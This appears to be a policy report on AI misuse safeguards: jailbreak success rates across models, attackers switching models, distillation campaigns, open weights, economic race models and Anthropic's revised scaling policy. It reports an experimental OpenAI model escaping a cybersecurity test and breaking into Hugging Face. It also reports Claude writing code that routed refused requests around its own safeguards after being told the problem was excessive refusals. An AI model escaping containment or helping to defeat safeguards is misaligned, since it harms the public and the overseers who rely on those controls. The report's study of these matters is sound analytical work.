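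FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on its test. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily discovered version of these common jailbreaks. Other companies already use all the necessary defences, though the best defences took them more than a year to develop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. It presents the standard as a minimum, since a model could meet it and still be vulnerable to a less common attack. Many of the defences it recommends are monitors and filters, which do not protect an open-weight model.

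### Results on newer models

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 2.9% for biological weapons and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.2% and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

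Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a low success rate per attempt can leave them a substantial chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards and 47% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a developer may notice them and ban the account. The figures also don't show whether Google's safeguards have improved since July, because Gray Swan counts single successes and FAR.AI counts reusable methods.

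Differences between models remain large. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in late November, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the strongest of 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the weakest, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A ranking can also go out of date without a new model release. SecureBio, a group that works on biological security, repeatedly gave models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts in October and early November. Most results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). A developer can loosen or tighten a closed model's safeguards at any time, so a single test shows only how the model behaved when it was tested.

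### Whether refused attackers go elsewhere

FAR.AI infers from its results that if one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker will probably try several others. The attacker then gives up, attracts attention or finds a model that helps. This is plausible, but a test without real attackers cannot show how often it happens.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's investigations. After the company banned the reseller platform that served virologists, the operator extended its mechanism for sending refused requests to other models and added a test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the problem as excessive refusals.

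Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, wanted to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but its safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw them switch to its older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

Defenders also switch to open-weight models when commercial models refuse their requests. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

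These cases show that determined users switch, but not how many do. A platform operator, an AI company and a security team are all more skilled than a typical fraudster. Anthropic's records also leave out anyone who never tried Claude.

Strict safeguards can prevent harm even when some people switch to a laxer model. Suppose half of the people whom a strict model refuses switch to a laxer one that can do 80% of what they wanted. The refusals then prevent 60% of the harm (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). If everyone switches and the laxer model is just as good, the refusals prevent none. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's records was an intermediate case, because the filters left that user with models that gave mostly clerical help.

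### Chinese tests of Chinese models

None of FAR.AI's four models was Chinese, but FAR.AI had tested a Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, and anyone could use it through DeepSeek's online service without downloading the weights.

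Chinese evaluators have also found serious weaknesses. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. As AI Safety in China reports, non-experts who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced jailbreaks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

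CAICT is a state-affiliated body and had little reason to exaggerate the faults of leading Chinese companies, which makes its results more credible. The published results covered only Chinese models, so they do not show that Chinese models were worse than American ones. The tests also took place about a year ago, and the accompanying report did not discuss CBRN weapons.

In 2026, the data company Dongbi and a Shanghai university put 313 high-risk science and technology questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a translation of a People's Daily article, cites the evaluation as a sign that China balances development with security, but gives no scores.

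### The dispute over open weights

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, nobody can monitor private use, and the developer cannot take the model back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that people can weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licences give little protection. Meta's licence banned military use of its open models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military work.

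The company Artificial Analysis accounts for this difference in a safety index it launched in December 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), it tests closed models through the developer's own service and open-weight models on local computers without outside filters. This fairly represents what a determined attacker would face, but it understates the protection when a business uses an open-weight model through a hosting company that adds filters.

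Open release is safest when the model is too weak to add much danger even without safeguards. OpenAI tried to test this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* found that the retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high biological risk. This is more informative than testing refusals that an attacker would remove. But the study dates from August 2025, and attackers may find better ways to retrain a model long after its release.

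Open models have improved since then. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

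If Epoch AI is right, the best open models of mid-October could hack about as well as the best closed models of March or April. Safeguards on a closed model would therefore mostly delay misuse. A six-month delay helps software companies, which can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything similar. It helps much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines often take years to develop. Raschka's three-month figure leaves out models that companies have not released, so the full delay between a new ability and its open release is longer.

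Supporters of openness reply that restrictions also have drawbacks. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to academics who study defence, but that those who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. Ion Stoica, a professor at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere, and objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

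Stoica's first argument is strong once an equally capable open model exists, because one more release then adds little danger. It is weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, because that release makes the ability available to everyone. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide on this basis and open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can limit its risks.

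Open models are also cheap and easy to adapt. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. OpenRouter's figures do not cover people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they reflect developers' choices more than AI use as a whole. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers also credit open weights with helping China to close its gap with the United States, which gives Beijing a strategic reason for openness in addition to a charitable one.

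Chinese state media emphasise the benefits for poorer countries. Global Times puts downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion and contrasts AI as a shared public good with AI as an asset that a few countries monopolise. Özcan and colleagues report a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America on the software-sharing site GitHub, which GitHub links indirectly to open AI tools. They found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models.

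Free weights alone do not give a poor country access. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Few users anywhere own computers with that much memory, and Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Most people there would need a smaller model or a hosting company. Open weights still help them, because hosting companies can compete on price and no single developer can cut a country off, the way foreign users of Fable 5 were cut off in June.

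### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can help open models catch up faster. The distilled model can learn to program or reason without learning to refuse harmful requests, because answers to ordinary requests contain few refusals. Its developer can still add safeguards of its own.

Anthropic warns, based on its own research, that distilling a frontier model could help another model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. That would make distillation hard to block with filters on dangerous subjects alone. But Anthropic published no figures for the effect, and a Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers also uses its own data and methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its model's ability came from Claude.

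The alleged scale of distillation campaigns against Claude has grown quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of prompting Claude more than 16 million times through over 24,000 fake accounts (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Either the campaign grew very fast or Anthropic later discovered much more of it.

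Its September report named seven Chinese companies, but they did not use every exchange with Claude as training material. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. It saved at least some of these for training. DeepSeek did something similar. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

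Anthropic got a rare view of how people use its competitors' models only because the developers of Kimi and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded user requests to Claude. One Kimi user, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Engineers working for a Chinese police force used DeepSeek to build a tool that compares people's movements with police records.

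Alibaba had not answered Global Times' request for comment when the newspaper reported the June accusation. Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it. SenseTime was among the companies accused three months later.

In September, after the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA had also alleged industrial-scale distillation, China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. When Anthropic's report appeared, the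 Foreign Ministry objected to what it called distortions and smears against China, according to Now財經台's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

Anthropic agrees with the Commerce Ministry that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects to fake accounts, stolen credentials and copying without permission. The ministry's defence of distillation does not address these objections. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's private logs. The American agencies' support makes the accusation somewhat more credible, though they may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other American developers.

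## Economic models of competition and safeguard spending

In most cases of misuse, nearly all of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the developer, such as the Ukrainian organisations whose email Russian hackers stole using Claude. The developer may lose some reputation or pay a fine, but it bears little of the harm itself. This externality gives it a financial reason to spend too little on safeguards, even if everyone who works there dislikes misuse. If a company bears a tenth of the harm, for example, it profits from a safeguard only if each dollar it spends prevents more than ten dollars of harm.

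Economists have tried to work out whether competition reduces companies' spending on safeguards. Their models are equations about imaginary companies, so they can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not how real companies behave.

### An example with two companies

Take two invented companies that sell similar AI models. Safeguards cost a company 10, in millions of dollars, say. If only one company has them, the other takes 15 in sales from it, because a product without safeguards comes out sooner and refuses fewer requests. Misuse through a company without safeguards costs that company 8 and the rest of the world 100. Each company's profit then changes as follows:

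| | Rival has safeguards | Rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| Company has safeguards | −10 | −25 |
| Company has none | +7 | −8 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 17 more without safeguards. Neither company invests, and the rest of the world loses 200.

Competition is only part of the reason the companies forgo safeguards. A company with no rival would also forgo them, because they cost 10 and prevent a loss of only 8. Competition raises the advantage of forgoing them from 2 to 17. The two companies would not want a pact to adopt safeguards either, since each loses 10 when both have them and 8 when neither does.

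If fines and damages raised an unsafe company's own loss from 8 to 40, a company without safeguards would end up at −25 when its rival has them and at −40 when its rival has none. Safeguards would leave it 15 better off in both cases, so both companies would invest in them, even though an unsafe company would still bear well under half of the total harm.

A company in this example invests in safeguards when L > C + S, where L is its own loss from misuse, C is the cost of safeguards, and S is the sales that a company with safeguards loses to one without. Here C + S is 25. If L is between 10 and 25, both companies would be better off if both had safeguards, but each would still gain by dropping its own. They then have a selfish reason to ask for a rule that binds them both. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who studies such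 races at the University of Chicago, offers this as one explanation for AI companies' public calls for regulation.

### Weakest links

The example assumes that each unsafe company adds its own 100 of harm. But misusers can "shop around", as Timm and colleagues put it. Suppose that a single gang does 100 of harm through whichever AI model will help it. If one company has safeguards and the other has none, the gang uses the unsafe one and still does 100 of harm. The company with safeguards has spent 10 and lost 15 in sales without preventing any harm.

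This is a pure weakest-link problem, and it becomes harder to solve as the number of companies grows. If each company independently has a 90% chance of having adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two companies and 43% with eight. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the number of developers offering the best available combination of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. A developer typically kept its place among them for only a few months.

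In practice, not all misusers switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and a less capable model may not do what they want. A careful developer's safeguards therefore prevent the most misuse when its AI model is far ahead of the others, because nobody can get the same ability elsewhere until a less careful rival catches up. Similarly, a government can impose strict rules on its own companies, but a hacker who wants to attack its hospitals can use an AI model from abroad.

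A loss that hits the whole industry changes each company's incentive to invest in safeguards. Suppose a disaster would lead governments to restrict all AI companies, costing each of them 30 no matter whose product the criminals used, with no other penalties. If its rival has safeguards, a company loses 10 with safeguards and 15 without them (a gain of 15 in sales minus 30). If its rival has none, the company loses 55 with safeguards (10 for the safeguards, 15 in lost sales and 30 from the restrictions) and 30 without them. Each company therefore invests only if it expects the other to. Inspections could help even without fines, by showing each company that its rival has safeguards.

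### The race to be first

Competition can also reduce safety by making developers hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

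A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, teams know nobody's ability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the extra risk ε of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety.

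A large μ means that ability decides the race more than cutting corners does. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

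As one would expect, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, information about rivals can also raise the risk, because a leading team has more reason to cut corners on safeguards when it knows a rival is close behind than when it knows nothing about its rivals' progress.

However, adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own ability and μ is large, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When both enmity and μ are low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than to know only their own.

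Some experimental evidence suggests that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Companies might behave differently because they face lawsuits and regulators, which the players did not.

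### Newer race models

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If either company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high, because racing is then no longer stable. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other.

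This result is discouraging for preventing misuse, since the companies in the model hold back only because a disaster would ruin them. Misuse that harms people outside a company may barely affect its profits, and it would then count as a low risk in the model however many people it harmed.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy helps in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams cannot respond at all. Developers constantly revise their safeguards and outsiders can test them, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond probably fits misuse better, which favours publishing test results.

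Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the hurry comes from the prize for being first and how much from the externality, the harm to others that companies don't pay for. In his illustrative scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses all human scientists. A common rule on how much computing they put into research would stretch this to 69 months. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe if the danger at full speed is 75%, and for 44% if it is 25%, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to slow them to the pace set by the common rule.

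In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. If one company can credibly commit to moving carefully, its rivals respond by slowing down too, and everyone may be better off. Gan warns, however, that rivals' reactions depend on how the prize works.

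In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more companies join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway. Giving each company more resources makes the outcome safer when there are few companies, but not when there are many.

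### What carries over to misuse

Armstrong and colleagues' model concerns accidents caused by the team that wins the race to build AI. In the model, a reckless team that comes last does no harm because nobody uses its AI. But a criminal can misuse the fifth-best AI model if it is good enough for the job. Having more developers therefore increases the danger of misuse even if none of them hurries.

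AI developers do face the pressure to save time that economic race models describe, as Anthropic showed when it launched Fable 5 before perfecting its biology filters. But the developer of a closed AI model can strengthen weak safeguards after release, whereas a disaster in the race models is final. Open-weight AI models are closer to the race models because their safeguards are harder to correct after release.

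These models can explain why companies hurry, but they can't be used to predict how much a company would spend on safeguards such as filters or investigators. Gan keeps safety effort fixed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety knowledge advances on its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two equal players, also treats the rate of learning about safety as given.

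One of Gan's results could mislead policymakers who worry about misuse. The result is that if all companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common pace. But publication would also give the discoveries to people who want a capable AI model without safeguards.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes misuse by non-experts who create new weapons of mass destruction among the risks it considers. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. If the advantage of being first seems greater than the risks of hurrying, both are likely to speed up. If the risks seem greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits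 and risks. Judging by their public statements, the Chinese and American governments do not, which could make cooperation harder than in the model.

### Tsoy's model of safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition. In the paper's economic model, one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it faces a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for data to train the chatbot to behave more safely.

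The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, each firm decides how much data of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

The symbols mean the following:

- c is the firm's cost per unit, including the cost of safety accidents but not the fee.
- a is what c would be with a perfectly trained AI model.
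- b is the size of the extra cost that imperfect safety training causes.
- k is the number of pieces of safety data that the firm collects itself.
- n is the number that the provider collects. The 1 stands for the safety that the AI model has before any of this extra training.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data suit the firm's own task.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulate.

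Suppose a is 50 cents, b is 20 cents, and ρ and β are both 0.5. If the provider collects 99 pieces of data and the firm none, the denominator is the square root of 10, and a unit costs about 56.3 cents. If the firm adds 90 pieces, the cost falls to 52 cents. The provider would have to collect 9,900 more pieces to lower the cost as much, because its data are less suited to the firm's task, but its data would help every firm at once.

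Each firm adds data until the savings from the last piece equal its cost. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but never by enough to reduce the total.

Competition makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains much less. The effect can be large. With five firms, β at 0.5 and products about halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for a safety level about 76% above the one that would maximise joint profit. (The safety level here is k + (n + 1)^ρ, the part of the formula that β acts on.)

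This does not mean that the firms invest more than the public would want, because total profit leaves out harm to other people. Adding competitors can reduce total investment, because each firm then earns less profit and so has less to gain from cutting its costs.

The provider may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits all the firms, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with each firm separately. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so when each bargains separately.

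Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grow, so the model is not evidence that competition would protect the public from AI-assisted biological weapons. It may not fit ordinary misuse very well either, because attackers look for the gaps that remain, so halving the average error rate may not halve the harm they do.

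The value of b also matters a great deal. If the victims are strangers and the firms are not fined, b is close to zero and the firms collect no safety data of their own. This is the situation of the unsafe company in the earlier example, which loses only 8 from misuse that costs everyone else 100.

### When competition raises safeguards

In the two-company example, competition lowers safeguards because customers prefer the product without them. If customers preferred the safer product, S would be negative and competition would encourage safeguards. A company whose own loss is only 8 would still spend 10 on safeguards if they brought in more than 2 in sales.

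Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make AI models behave as their developers intend. Customers do want models that follow instructions reliably, but that reliability may also make a model more useful to criminals, so better alignment of this kind does not necessarily reduce misuse.

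The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, argues that competition can produce well-behaved AI if buyers understand how likely and how severe the risks are. It thinks buyers' understanding is arguably improving, as researchers publish more tests and laws such as California's SB 53 make developers disclose safety information. But buyers also have to care about the risk. A company that connects an AI model to its own payment system has a strong reason to want one that thieves cannot hijack, while a chemist gains almost nothing personally from a filter that blocks a harmless question. Competition is therefore more likely to improve protection against hijacking than safeguards against using AI to make weapons.

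Drug companies also compete hard without racing to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, liability, and doctors and patients who strongly prefer medicines with a good safety record. All these pressures are much weaker for AI companies. A bad drug also usually harms the patient who takes it, while misuse of an AI model mostly harms people other than the user. Market pressure alone would therefore probably do less for AI safeguards than for drug safety, even if AI customers were just as well informed.

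Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can cause companies to release AI too early when the first to release gains an advantage. This is more likely the more similar the companies' technologies are. But competition can also make companies delay release, because each would rather learn from a rival's release first. For example, a developer could see which jailbreaks people use against a rival's product before releasing its own.

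### Liability, insurance and minimum standards

Liability works in the two-company example because it raises L above 25, but it works less well if the company cannot pay the damages. A company worth only 20 can lose at most 20, whatever a court orders. If its rival has safeguards, the company loses 5 by skipping its own (a gain of 15 in sales minus 20) and 10 by having them, so it skips them. If its rival has none, the company loses 20 by skipping safeguards and 25 by having them, so it still skips them. Hardly any company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. Victims also have to show which AI model the criminal used, which may be impossible if the criminal ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

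Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability between the provider and its business customers changes neither profits nor safety spending, because the provider charges higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it may lower spending, because it makes the whole business less profitable.

Compulsory insurance could solve part of the payment problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, and predicts that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures in return. For this to work against misuse, insurers would need to tell strong safeguards from weak ones and keep checking them as new jailbreaks appear.

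A minimum standard doesn't require tracing harm or collecting damages. In the two-company example, a rule that both companies must have safeguards costs each of them 2 compared with having none, and saves the rest of the world 200. Tsoy also finds that minimum standards never reduce total safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI.

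Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) disagree in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They study a general developer that builds an AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In a simple version of this setup, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50.

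Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.38 but requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.38 by itself. The developer then makes a profit of 0.19, half of the 0.38 in revenue, up from 0.1875. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. The rule has lowered safety from 0.50 to 0.38.

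This happens only when the required level is below what the companies would have reached anyway. Regulators can avoid the problem by setting standards for both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each makes 0.25 and safety doubles. Both gain because the rule guarantees that the other will meet its standard.

Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their omission of competition among specialists. Laufer and colleagues' more optimistic result also may not apply to misuse. Companies in their model gain from strict standards because safety brings in revenue, but customers may not pay more for a filter that refuses their requests. The warning about weak rules still seems useful. A law that made only app companies screen for dangerous requests could give the developer a reason to cut back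 on refusal training, which protects every app.

### Deregulating in order to win

If a standard binds only one of the two companies, that company ends up at −25 and its rival at +7. If the rival is foreign, the government that sets the standard may worry about losing the whole industry. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

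Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters. The policy makes sense only if a faster country gains a lasting lead, rules slow companies down, and the lead is worth more to national security than the protection the country gives up. Abiri disputes all three assumptions.

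The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The short lag of open models behind closed ones is further evidence, though even a few months' lead leaves time to repair many software flaws.

Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow companies down. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help innovation, but much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. Car makers had years to adapt to emission standards, whereas an AI developer may stay at the frontier for only a few months, so a delay of a few weeks matters much more to it.

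Abiri's case is strongest on misuse. A country that drops safeguards to get ahead of its rivals also makes its AI models more useful to those rivals' hackers and propagandists, and to criminals at home. He expects the harm to appear first in cyberattacks and disinformation, and later in biological weapons, as AI models become able to guide small groups through work that once required a state laboratory. If every country drops safeguards for the same reason, they all lose protection without gaining a lasting advantage.

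Supporters of deregulation could reply that strict rules at home achieve little if foreign AI models without safeguards are just as capable. The weakest-link problem supports this argument, but only when the foreign models are as capable. A country whose companies are ahead controls access to abilities that misusers cannot yet get elsewhere. It therefore loses the most protection by dropping its safeguards, although its leaders may also be the most anxious to stay ahead.

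## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Companies' own decisions are the most direct evidence of how competition affects safeguards, but a single decision can have several causes. A company may drop a promise because it fears its rivals or because it found the promise impossible to keep, and it may delay a model simply because the model is not finished. Safeguards also address different risks. Filters that block requests for help with weapons reduce misuse, while stronger barriers around a model in training mainly stop it from escaping. The best-known pauses of 2026 had more to do with escape and theft than with possible misuse by customers.

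Employees of frontier developers confirm that the pressure exists. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI research. They said that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. However, they were referring to the speed of research, not to spending on misuse filters, which cause much shorter delays.

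### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise covered releases as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

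The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains this promise. It separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic thus gives the weakest-link problem as a reason for loosening its own rules. It acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the policy in anticipation.

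Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease its AI safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

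The company also had reasons unrelated to rivals. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had described the highest level of protection against theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible". Any of these reasons could explain the change by itself, so the case does not show how much competition contributed, although Anthropic put competition first among its reasons.

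In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and he asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

The change weakened protection against misuse less than the headlines suggested. Regardless of what rivals do, Anthropic still promises safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards are access controls, continuous testing for jailbreaks, and filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

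The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it commits to itself is bigger for models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. It recommends that the industry secure these models well enough that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak them. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, and to study the most likely threats and advise policymakers on them.

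The threshold for this higher level therefore matters a lot. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised the definition, saying the new one better matched the threat. It released Mythos 5 shortly afterwards and judged the model to be below the level. The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the definition to suit the model. But the company writes the definition, runs the tests and sells the product, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

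In May 2025, Anthropic first applied a stricter safeguards standard and also excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the standard's security requirements. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unprotected model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable for ordinary misusers, but the exclusion also made the standard easier to meet.

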